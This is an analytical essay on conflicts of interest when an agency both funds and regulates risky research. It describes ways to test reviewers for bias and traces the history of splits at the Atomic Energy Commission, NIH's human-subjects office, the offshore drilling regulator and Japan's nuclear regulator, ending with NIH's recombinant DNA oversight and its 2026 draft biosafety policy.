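An investigator can start by comparing a reviewer's decisions on its own agency's projects with its decisions on outside projects. The comparison should include conditions, delays and penalties as well as approval rates, and should match projects by pathogen, type of experiment and laboratory safety level. A large gap between well-matched projects suggests favoritism, although unrecorded differences could still explain it. A reviewer that is equally lenient with everyone, perhaps because its agency promotes the whole field, will pass this test.

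The data needed to test for bias may not exist. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025) reports 196 inspections, of which CDC conducted 119, APHIS 24 and the two together 53. To test for favoritism, an outsider would also need to know who owned each laboratory, who led the inspection and what the inspectors found. For the P3CO reviews, comparing sponsored and unsponsored projects is impossible because NIH was considering funding every project that reached HHS.

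Blind re-review avoids this problem. The investigator takes a random sample of past proposals, both approved and refused, and removes the applicants' names, the sponsor's name and the original decision. Experts with no stake in the sponsor then judge the proposals by the original criteria. Ideally, two separate panels do this, because how often they disagree with each other shows how much disagreement to expect without bias. If both panels refuse many projects that the agency approved, and approve few that it refused, the agency is probably too lenient. The reverse pattern suggests that it is too cautious.

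Re-review measures agreement with other experts, who may also be wrong. Many virologists depend on NIH grants, so a panel of them could share the agency's bias. Blinding may also fail in a small field, since specialists could recognize a proposal from the Wisconsin or Dutch bird flu laboratory without seeing a name. Including experts in biosafety and other dangerous technologies would help with the shared bias, but it would not stop specialists on the panel from recognizing proposals.

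Neither test will find dangerous projects that never reached the reviewer. To find those, an investigator must sample the proposals that staff decided not to refer and ask independent scientists whether any of them met the definition. Finding some that did would show that staff had missed them, but not why. If the agency was especially keen to fund most of the missed proposals, bias becomes a more likely explanation than an unclear rule or carelessness.

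A sample with no mistakes is reassuring only if it is large enough. If staff did not refer 300 proposals, and independent scientists check 60 of them at random and find no mistakes, there could still be about a dozen mistakes among the 300. The investigator also needs scientific expertise, which the Inspector General's auditors lacked in the EcoHealth case.

Checking whether the agency enforced its conditions requires less scientific judgment. An investigator can list each condition and deadline, find out whether the researchers complied, and record what the agency did if they didn't. A published scale of penalties makes this easier because an outsider with access to the records can compare what happened with what the scale requires. For example, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives laboratories with several serious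 or repeated violations 30 days from receiving the inspection report to fix them, unless they adopt a corrective plan with regular progress reports.

Weak enforcement can also come from a shortage of staff. In 2016, CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to process its inspection reports and missed its 30-day target for 27% of them, partly because of workload. If reports are equally late for all laboratories, the agency probably needs more inspectors. If they are late mainly for its own laboratories, a conflict of interest is a more likely explanation.

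### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose an agency approved 30 of 40 proposals, and a blind panel would have approved only 20. Of the 14 proposals they disagree on, the agency approved 12 and the panel would have approved the other two. If neither were more lenient, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The agency is very likely more lenient than the panel.

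The same test is nearly useless with only four proposals. If the panel disagreed with the agency on all four, the disagreements would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The approval rate in the four P3CO reviews therefore could not have shown whether HHS was biased.

A run of approvals on its own is even less informative, because it depends on which proposals reach the reviewer. If researchers have already removed the most dangerous experiments, a fair reviewer might approve 90% of the rest. That reviewer would approve four in a row about 66% of the time, and a reviewer who approved everything would always do so.

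NIH was slow to ask for EcoHealth's overdue progress report, and that case alone shows that the agency failed to enforce a deadline. To show that sponsorship was the reason, an investigator would have to find out how quickly NIH pursued late reports from other grantees, including those whose research it cared less about.

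## What happened when agencies that promoted and regulated were split

Another way to study dual mandates is to look at what happened when governments ended them. The best-documented case is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress abolished in 1974.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's three jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a virtual government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies, largely because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The new law required the same agency to continue making weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), an official history from the AEC's successor as regulator.

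A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. For the permit, the AEC required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, so some safety questions could stay open during construction. The AEC's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, each reviewed the application and made recommendations to the five commissioners. The commissioners made the final decision, and they were also responsible for weapons and reactor development.

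The AEC gradually separated its regulators from its promoters. In 1961 it put regulation under a separate director, and in 1963 it moved the two staffs to different places. But both still answered to the same commissioners, who did far more work on development than on regulation. By 1974 about 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees worked in regulation, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The regulators had one laboratory of their own, while all the AEC's technical facilities together were worth $9.7 billion. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished" by comparison.

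### Approving a reactor against expert advice

An early case shows how promotion could affect a safety decision. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The AEC's staff were more optimistic, because the group had agreed to run tests that would answer the experts' questions.

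The commissioners approved the permit in August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program." The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress in June that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

This is stronger evidence of bias than most safety reviews provide, because a commissioner gave the promotional goal as his reason for departing from normal practice. In the AEC's defense, the permit was conditional, and the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could run the reactor. But refusing an operating license is harder once a company has spent millions of dollars on a plant.

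Before the vote, the AEC had refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had its staff study whether to create separate agencies. The staff advised against it, mainly because they thought qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. In 1957 Congress chose a milder reform that gave the expert committee a basis in law, made the committee's reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because Congress had attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, which insured reactor owners against the cost of accidents.

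The reform made disagreements easier to see but did not change who settled them. The Joint Committee was not a neutral overseer either, because it wanted nuclear power quickly and kept threatening to make the AEC build reactors itself if private companies were too slow.

### The disputes that discredited the AEC

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, which estimated that the worst accident its scientists could envisage at a nuclear power plant might kill 3,400 people, though they thought such an accident extremely unlikely. When scientists updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the much larger reactors companies were then designing, the worst case rose to as many as 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update, and the working papers came out only in 1973, after critics demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. Because the AEC was also promoting these reactors, the public had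 good reason to suspect its motives for withholding the number, even though a frightening number without a reliable probability can mislead people.

The larger reactors also created a technical problem. If a big pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt even after the reactor had shut down, because radioactive decay would keep heating it. The AEC had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in any radioactivity, but in 1967 its task force concluded that a melted core might break through. Safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps water into the reactor after a leak, and engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

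The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to provide that evidence, but the project fell badly behind, partly because of weak management and a change of design. The AEC also moved money from it and other safety research to breeder reactors, over the objections of its regulatory staff and the outside experts. No individual reviewer could have prevented the damage the dual mandate did here, because an agency intent on developing breeders controlled the budget for the experiments its regulators needed.

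In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of the water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the AEC's methods for predicting how real cooling systems would perform. It did not show that those systems would fail, because the test equipment was a poor model of a power reactor.

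The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. It decided to issue interim rules before its task force on the problem had finished. When these rules failed to satisfy critics, it held public hearings that began in early 1972, lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's own experts disagreed in public about the rules. The AEC finally made what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions.

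This record does not show that the AEC ignored safety. The interim rules in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which would force some plants to run at lower power, and the regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously. The AEC lost credibility mostly because it acted secretly and hastily to avoid licensing delays and a public debate that might slow the growth of nuclear power.

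The AEC suffered another defeat in July 1971, when it lost a lawsuit that environmentalists had brought over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if somebody raised them. The judges ruled that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act."

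The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, agreed with his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles, and described the agency as mainly a referee. So the AEC had begun to distance itself from the industry three years before Congress split the agency.

Some of the complaints against the AEC had little to do with its dual mandate. Environmentalists wanted it to stop nuclear plants from discharging hot water that could harm fish. It refused because the law gave it authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. A separate regulator under the same law would also have had to refuse. The AEC did show a promoter's bias when members of Congress proposed to extend its powers. It opposed the bills unless fossil fuel plants faced the same rule, because it feared they would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage.

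### Why Congress split the AEC in 1974

By the early 1970s, critics were attacking the AEC's dual mandate directly, and one compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. Papers from the time suggest that Congress split the agency at least as much because of energy policy as because it agreed with the critics.

President Nixon's first plan, in 1971, would have moved policy and funding for the AEC's research into a new natural resources department but left the AEC otherwise unchanged, with its regulators still inside. His June 1973 plan proposed a single agency for research on all kinds of energy, built around the AEC's laboratories, and a separate commission to license nuclear plants. As the energy shortage worsened that autumn, Nixon asked Congress to pass this part of the plan by itself, arguing that the country needed to become self-sufficient in energy.

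The Senate Committee on Government Operations listed consolidating energy research and upgrading nuclear regulation as purposes of the bill, then described separating regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose." In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file that advised President Ford to sign, budget officials also put energy research first and separation second, calling separation "a reform long sought by many groups." The U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) begins with the nation's energy needs, then declares that separating the AEC's licensing work from its other functions is in the public interest.

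The order of a list is weak evidence of motive. The change between Nixon's two plans is better evidence, because the first plan shows that the government was willing to reorganize energy research without ending the AEC's conflict of interest. The energy crisis therefore probably explains why Congress acted when it did. The conflict of interest helps explain why Congress gave the licensing staff their own agency instead of moving them with the laboratories into the new research agency.

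In *Atomic Fission*, the first detailed history of how the act passed, Wellock and Boyle (2025) also treat the breakup as part of a larger story about energy. Boyle, the Energy Department's chief historian, said the book highlights "the various factors" behind the AEC's abolition (Department of Energy, 2025).

The split's supporters wanted different things from it. Environmental groups wanted a regulator strong enough to stand up to the industry, while Nixon wanted one that would license plants faster. Even the AEC asked for the separation in 1973. This broad support made the law easier to pass, but it did not settle whether the new regulator should be stricter or faster.

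### What the split changed in nuclear regulation

On January 19, 1975, about 6,320 AEC employees went to the new Energy Research and Development Administration and about 1,970 to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, also took over weapons production, so the split did not separate the weapons plants from their sponsor.

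The clearest change was that the final decision in a case like the Detroit breeder would now rest with commissioners whose only job was regulation and who had no reactors of their own to develop. Walker and Wellock judge that developmental priorities were less likely to override the NRC's safety decisions than they had been to override those of the AEC's regulatory staff.

The split also changed who controlled safety research. Under the administration's original bill, the regulator would have had to rely on the research agency's staff or on outside contractors. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this would leave the separation incomplete, and the final law gave the NRC its own research office. This directly addressed the problem in Idaho, where the AEC had been able to divert safety research money to breeder reactors. The committee still expected the NRC to use the research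 agency's laboratories, so its bill guaranteed access to them.

Little changed in many other respects. The NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff and did the same licensing and rule-writing. In March 1979, four years after the split, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Like the AEC, the NRC had assumed that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe, but this accident began with a valve that stuck open. The emergency cooling system started correctly, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and turned it down to a trickle.

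Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to do this, required better training for operators and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site. Congress had removed the conflict of interest in 1975, but the regulators kept some of the AEC's mistaken assumptions until the accident exposed them.

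The NRC did revise one optimistic judgment it had inherited from the AEC, which in 1972 had commissioned a study of how likely a severe accident was. The final version, released in 1975, found that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics objected that the data did not support the claims about relative risks in the study's summary. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. An agency with a duty to promote nuclear power would have had a strong reason to keep citing it.

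The NRC (2014) wrote that by separating the regulator from the promoter, the United States had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight." The NRC has reason to approve of the split, which created it. Credibility is also different from safety, since people may trust a separate regulator more even if it makes the same decisions as its predecessor. Separation did not guarantee trust either. After Three Mile Island, support for nuclear power fell, and in one survey opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters for the first time.

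### Moving the protection of research subjects out of NIH

NIH pays for much of the medical research done on people in the United States. Until 2000 it also housed the Office for Protection from Research Risks, which made sure universities protected those people. The office policed experiments that its parent agency had chosen and funded. In June 2000, HHS moved this work to the department's central leadership and renamed the office the Office for Human Research Protections. The move followed years of criticism and the 1999 death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

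The office was already enforcing the rules more strongly before it left NIH, so its toughness afterward cannot simply be credited to independence. In May 1999, while still part of NIH, it suspended research at Duke University's medical center for several days, and by early 2000 it had taken similar action against the University of Illinois at Chicago and the University of Alabama at Birmingham. After the move, in July 2001, it suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study.

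The move also left the office in the same department as NIH, and in 2013 the two disagreed about an NIH-funded trial on premature babies. The office told the University of Alabama at Birmingham that the trial's consent forms had not properly explained the risks. NIH's leaders publicly defended the trial, and the office put its enforcement action on hold while it prepared clearer guidance. Many doctors and ethicists also thought the office was wrong, so it may have paused for good reasons. In 2017 the HHS Inspector General found that the office had generally done its enforcement work independently, but recommended changes to strengthen that independence.

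### Splitting the offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, sold companies the right to drill for oil in federal waters, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. A presidential commission concluded that the agency's interest in revenue had conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe. It also found that the agency lacked money and technical expertise, which a reorganization alone would not supply.

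The Interior Secretary ordered the agency's breakup within a month of the explosion. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, the department split the remaining staff between a bureau that managed leasing and one that regulated safety, so the officials who inspected rigs no longer worked for the people who sold leases.

But both bureaus remained in the Interior Department and reported to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission had wanted more protection for the safety regulator, including a director with a fixed term, but Congress did not provide it. In 2016 GAO reported that the safety bureau had made limited progress on weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement that dated from the old agency.

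### Japan's regulator and the treaty rule on separation

International law has required some separation in nuclear power since the 1990s. Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges each member country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention covers land-based civilian nuclear power plants. It does not define "effective" or require the regulator to be in a different ministry. Countries report on their own compliance and question one another at regular meetings, but face no penalty for falling short.

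Japan had joined the convention long before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, but its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, still belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority and placed it under the environment ministry. Parliament must approve the appointment of its five commissioners. The law also restricted staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, because officials who hope to return to a ministry have a reason not to offend it. Most of the first staff still came from the old agency, because few other people in Japan knew how to regulate a reactor.

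The new authority issued much stricter safety standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Such a refusal is better evidence of independence than the agency's formal structure. The separation is incomplete, though. Under a 2023 law, the trade ministry decides whether reactors may operate for more than 40 years, while the authority checks whether the aging plants are safe.

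### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Governments usually split an agency after a scandal or an accident, when they are also changing its rules, budget and leaders. If regulation then improves, any of these changes could be the reason. Figures from the Senate Committee on Government Operations show how much changed at the AEC before the split:

| Fiscal year | Spending on regulation | Share of combined spending on regulation and civilian reactor development | Nuclear plants operating, planned or under construction |
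|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $9 million | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1970 | $12 million | 5.2% | 114 |
| 1972 | $27 million | 9.4% | 177 |
| 1973 | $45 million | 13.4% | 194 |
| 1974 | $54 million | 14.0% | 247 |
| 1975 (proposed) | $68 million | 13.4% | 297 |

Spending on regulation rose sixfold in five years while the AEC was still promoting nuclear power. The number of plants more than doubled, but spending per plant rose too.

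The committee expected the regulators' operating budget to grow from $54.4 million in 1974 to $125.4 million in the new commission's first year, but little of the increase was new spending caused by the split. Safety research, which the AEC's development side had managed until then, accounted for $53 million of the new total, and the AEC had already requested most of the remaining increase. The committee expected the whole reorganization to add only about $4 million a year in net costs.

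Staff numbers are misleading in the same way. The committee expected the regulatory staff to grow from 1,400 to 1,923, but the AEC's own budget request would have raised the number to 1,745 without any split. Only about a third of the expected increase came with the reorganization.

Timing creates a similar problem in the offshore case, because the Interior Department issued tougher drilling rules in October 2010, a year before the separate safety bureau existed. In Japan, no reactor operated between September 2013 and August 2015, so the absence of another reactor accident in those years is little or no evidence that the new regulator was effective.

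Accident records are a poor test of whether a split worked, even when activity stays the same. Suppose an industry has a 5% chance of a serious accident every year and splitting its regulator makes no difference. A government that splits the regulator after an accident still has about a 77% chance of seeing no serious accidents in the next five years, and it may credit the split. For the same reason, one accident four years after the AEC's breakup does not show that the breakup failed.

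A fairer test would compare an office that moved with a similar one that stayed. The NIH case might allow this, because the old office had also overseen the treatment of laboratory animals, and HHS left that work at NIH when it moved the protection of human subjects. If enforcement had risen after 2000 for human subjects but not for animals, the move would be a more likely explanation than a change in attitude across the department. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the deaths and scandals that led to the move concerned research on people.

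## Weighing the case for keeping review inside the funding agency

The Atomic Energy Commission lost its regulatory staff after years of public fights over reactor safety. In the 1970s, NIH was the main funder of genetic engineering research in the United States and also wrote the safety rules for that research. It faced similar criticism but kept both roles. People still make the arguments used then for leaving safety review with the funder, and some of those arguments are good.

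### What a funder knows and can change

An agency that has funded a field for decades employs people who can tell from a proposal what the experiment would really do. A new review body would have to find such people, and many of the best already work for the funder or depend on its grants. In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), Felicia Goodrum and more than 150 other virologists described the oversight that already governed their work and offered policymakers their expertise. They also complained that critics had confused legitimate questions about safety with uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19.

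But people who know how to do an experiment may know little about how it could hurt anyone. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and putting it into bacteria or viruses. After one working group proposed detailed safety rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British scientist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked which of its members had experience with germs that could cause an epidemic. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that they sheepishly admitted they probably had too little. A separate reviewer can also hire or consult the funder's experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, began with the AEC's own regulatory staff.

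Funders also see proposals early, when researchers can still change them. In the earlier example, an experiment had $10 million in benefits and an expected loss of $20 million. Suppose a weakened virus would reduce the benefit to $8 million and the expected loss to $2 million. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the original experiment should reject it, and society gains nothing. If a program officer suggests the weakened virus at the start, the result is a net gain of $6 million.

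This is a strong argument for early review, but the early reviewer doesn't have to be the funder. Even the HHS group, which saw proposals late, recommended changes to the bird flu projects. Informal redesign also leaves little record. When researchers dropped dangerous experiments to avoid P3CO review, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had dropped enough.

A funder can refuse a grant, attach conditions or stop paying, which gives it power that an adviser lacks. NIH's recombinant DNA rules eventually bound every institution that received federal money, and the National Academies noted that companies, local governments and foreign countries voluntarily adopted versions of them. However, this power comes from the grant, so a separate body could also use it if the government ordered the funder not to release any money until that body agreed. The power is also useful only if the funder is willing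 to use it, and NIH took nearly two years to ask EcoHealth for an overdue report. It also does not reach researchers who take no government money.

### Who should weigh the benefits against the risks

Somebody has to decide whether an experiment's benefits justify its risks. An agency responsible for both the benefits and the risks cannot blame another agency for a bad decision, and it has a reason to care about useful research that never happens as well as about accidents. A body that reviews only risk may refuse too much, as critics have said of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

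The first half of this argument is weak where accidents are rare, because outsiders can hold an agency responsible only for mistakes they can see.

The worry about excessive caution is more serious, but it depends partly on how the law defines the reviewer's job. The law can require a separate body to consider benefits, or it can have that body enforce a limit on risk and let the funder choose among the projects below that limit. NIH itself used a test of risk alone for recombinant DNA. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that every action the NIH director approved had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment," even when the action relaxed a rule. It also says that NIH lowered its safety requirements significantly as scientists learned more. A test of risk alone can therefore let research go ahead, at least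 when new evidence keeps showing that the risk is small.

### How NIH came to write the rules for recombinant DNA

Scientists invited NIH to take on the job. The early experiments often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that the experiments might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments and NIH to set up a committee to write safety guidelines. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended and adopted the conference's conclusions as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, banned some experiments and required special laboratories or weakened organisms for others.

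The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called NIH's roles as funder and regulator an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He also thought that regulation by the main funder would threaten scientific freedom. A conflicted reviewer can frighten the researchers it funds as well as favor them. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, had told the Asilomar conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone. In a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), critics wrote that "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" where their own work was concerned.

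Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director from 1975 to 1981, wanted guidelines instead of a law. He thought that scientists would accept guidelines more readily and that NIH could revise them as knowledge improved. He worried that cities and states would adopt conflicting rules, or that Congress would pass a rigid law out of fear. He also believed that the country needed no new oversight beyond NIH's committee.

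Fredrickson tried to answer the charge of self-dealing with openness. NIH let the public attend the committee's meetings and published volumes of letters, draft bills and other documents from the controversy. At a forum in March 1977, even a representative of Friends of the Earth, which wanted much stricter control, congratulated NIH on distributing documents so widely. But Fredrickson also issued the guidelines before NIH had finished an environmental impact statement, because he thought it urgent to let the research proceed. Critics expected this kind of choice from a funder, although the guidelines were strict.

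At the same forum, Fredrickson made a concession that weakens the case for inside review. In *An overview of the role of NIH and other Federal Agencies* (1977), he said that NIH was not a regulatory agency and did not intend to become one. Since NIH had helped set the standards, he thought it would be "inappropriate for NIH to assume inspection and enforcement authorities." His position was therefore closer to a division of labor than to full control by the funder. He also chaired a committee of federal agencies that had found that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research, and he told the forum that federal standards were very much needed.

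### The 1977 proposals for a separate commission

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. The main Senate bill, Edward Kennedy's S. 1217, would have created an 11-member national commission made up mostly of non-biologists. Research would also have needed approval from local committees, with a third of each committee's seats reserved for non-biologists with no connection to the institution.

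In *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, Fields reported the objections of Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology. Halvorson pointed out that in four years of experiments, adding foreign DNA to bacteria had either reduced their ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. He thought the local committees would "delegate too much authority to lay people." In June 1977, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against the Kennedy bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

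Not all scientists opposed legislation. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University told the March forum that, to his own surprise, he wanted a federal law because different local rules would lead to chaos.

Halvorson's evidence that the experiments were safer than people had feared was a good reason to loosen the rules, but not to prefer NIH to a commission, which could have read the same evidence. Halvorson's objection to lay members is stronger on technical questions, such as whether a strain of bacteria can survive outside the laboratory, than on how much risk the public should accept.

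The Senate bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both passed committee, but neither reached a floor vote, according to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. A much weaker 1980 bill, which would only have required researchers not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, also failed. Congress never endorsed NIH's dual role. It was divided over what to do, and the fear behind the bills was fading.

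### How NIH widened its advisory committee

While Congress argued, the committee changed a great deal. The table combines details from Johnson and the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Date | Membership of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee |
|---|---|
| At first | Mostly specialists in molecular biology and related fields, with no experts in epidemiology, infectious disease, plants or occupational health |
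| April 1975 | NIH added experts in fields such as epidemiology and infectious disease. |
| 1976 | Two nontechnical members joined, one of them only after NIH had issued the guidelines. In September the charter began to require plant experts. |
| December 1978 | Fourteen new members joined, including six non-biologists. The charter began to require occupational health specialists, and other federal agencies sent nonvoting representatives. |
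| September 1980 | Nine members came from molecular biology and related fields, seven from other sciences, and eight from law, public policy, the environment, and public or occupational health. |

The largest change came from above NIH. Joseph Califano, who headed HHS's predecessor, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, insisted on it in 1978. Fredrickson feared that laypeople would not understand the science, but he came to support the change after seeing that the new members, and a new chairman who had served in Congress, reduced the political conflict.

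The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a reasonable way to deal with the personal interests of molecular biologists, though NIH could have done it sooner. Critics had said that one early draft of the guidelines suited experiments the researchers were already planning. Members with no stake in those experiments could object to such a draft.

Widening the committee did not solve what the office called an "institutional" conflict. The committee only gave advice, and the NIH director made the final decisions, except on the 1978 revision, which needed Califano's approval. The office thought regulation conflicted with NIH's mission of promoting research and suggested that another agency, or another part of the department, might be better suited to overseeing the guidelines. It also doubted that NIH would act aggressively to control industry, which the guidelines did not legally bind.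 But the office praised the system for combining scientific advice with safeguards such as public comment, and saw it as a possible model for other risky technologies.

In April 1981 two biologists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties for breaking them. A working group disagreed, but in September the wider committee drafted its own proposal, which would still have made the guidelines voluntary. Susan Gottesman, an NIH scientist who chaired the working group, offered an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. The committee chose her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and NIH accepted it.

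So the committee could change its mind after NIH had published both options, and a scientist on the funder's own staff led the argument for keeping the rules binding. The totals do not show whether the lay members changed the outcome.

### What later experience supports

NIH revised its rules quickly, whereas Congress passed no law on the subject. After the major revision at the end of 1978, NIH reissued the rules in January 1980, November 1980, July 1981 and April 1982. Under the 1978 procedure, it had to publish a proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public.

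The changes also followed the evidence. By 1978 NIH had concluded that the first guidelines were unnecessarily strict, so an agency with strong reasons to encourage the research had at first been too cautious. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used, and in 1981 it exempted work with the strain altogether. Experts had come to think that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ.

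But most of these revisions gave researchers more freedom, which a funder has little reason to resist. They are weak evidence of how quickly it would tighten or clarify a rule when that might stop projects it wants. HHS, for example, went years without clarifying the wording of the P3CO referral rule after GAO asked it to. Congress can also create a separate regulator and let it write the technical rules, so the details need not be fixed in statute.

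Flexibility can also weaken safeguards, because an agency that can set up an advisory committee without a new law can usually narrow the committee's job in the same way. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve experiments that put genes into patients and left the decision to the Food and Drug Administration, which already had statutory authority over them. In 2018 the government proposed to change the purpose and scope of the NIH advisory committee as part of a plan to cut duplicate reviews. PRIM&R, an association for people who work on research ethics, supported removing redundant rules but objected to the changes to the committee.

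Nobody accidentally created an epidemic germ in the first three decades of recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine. This is good evidence that the research was safer than people had feared, but little evidence about the quality of NIH's review, because a careless reviewer would have had the same record if the experiments were nearly harmless. We also can't infer much about H5N1 from experience with K-12, because H5N1 was already deadly before anybody altered it.

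The recombinant DNA case therefore supports two of the arguments for keeping review inside the funding agency, that a funder can act quickly and that its rules can spread widely. It gives much less support to the claim that a funder will stop a dangerous project it wants, because NIH rarely faced that choice.

### NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026

NIH is now trying to extend the same system. On August 19, 2026, it published a draft policy that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, and it took comments until October 19. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new rules would cover laboratory research with any biohazard that poses a known or potential risk to human health. They would thus apply to natural germs that cause human disease, as well as to genetically modified organisms other than plants. They would bind NIH's own laboratories and every institution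 that receives NIH money, and would cover those institutions' research even when somebody else pays for it.

Under this policy, NIH would use its grants as leverage over research it does not fund. A university that wants NIH grants would have to follow NIH's rules even in a laboratory that a company or charity funds. NIH could make this change without waiting for Congress. But the policy would not cover a private laboratory with no NIH money, and in its request for comment, NIH asks how to encourage such laboratories to comply voluntarily.

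The draft would move much of the review closer to the researchers. According to a summary of the changes from NIH (2026), local biosafety committees must now get NIH's approval before lowering the safety precautions for any project. Under the draft, NIH would keep this power for first requests involving the two most dangerous classes of germs, and local committees would decide on requests involving less dangerous germs. A single committee member could approve some lower-risk research. Each committee would still need at least two members from outside the institution, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules.

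In return, institutions would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years. Institutions would also have to post all incident reports on a public website. At present, anyone who wants the reports institutions send to NIH must request them under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026), NIH asks for plain language so that the public can follow what happened.

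Public incident reports would be an improvement, because outsiders could compare accident rates across institutions and see whether the rates rose after local committees gained more power. But NIH would still have a conflict of interest, because it would review reports from research it had funded, could demand further safety measures, and would decide whether some of the most dangerous germs needed fewer precautions.

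The policy of July 2026, however, sends federal review of dangerous gain-of-function research to a single independent body that serves all agencies, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. If both policies take effect, NIH will oversee many ordinary laboratory risks while the independent body reviews the most dangerous proposals. This division is sensible as long as someone without a stake in the project decides which proposals count as the most dangerous.

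### When inside review is defensible

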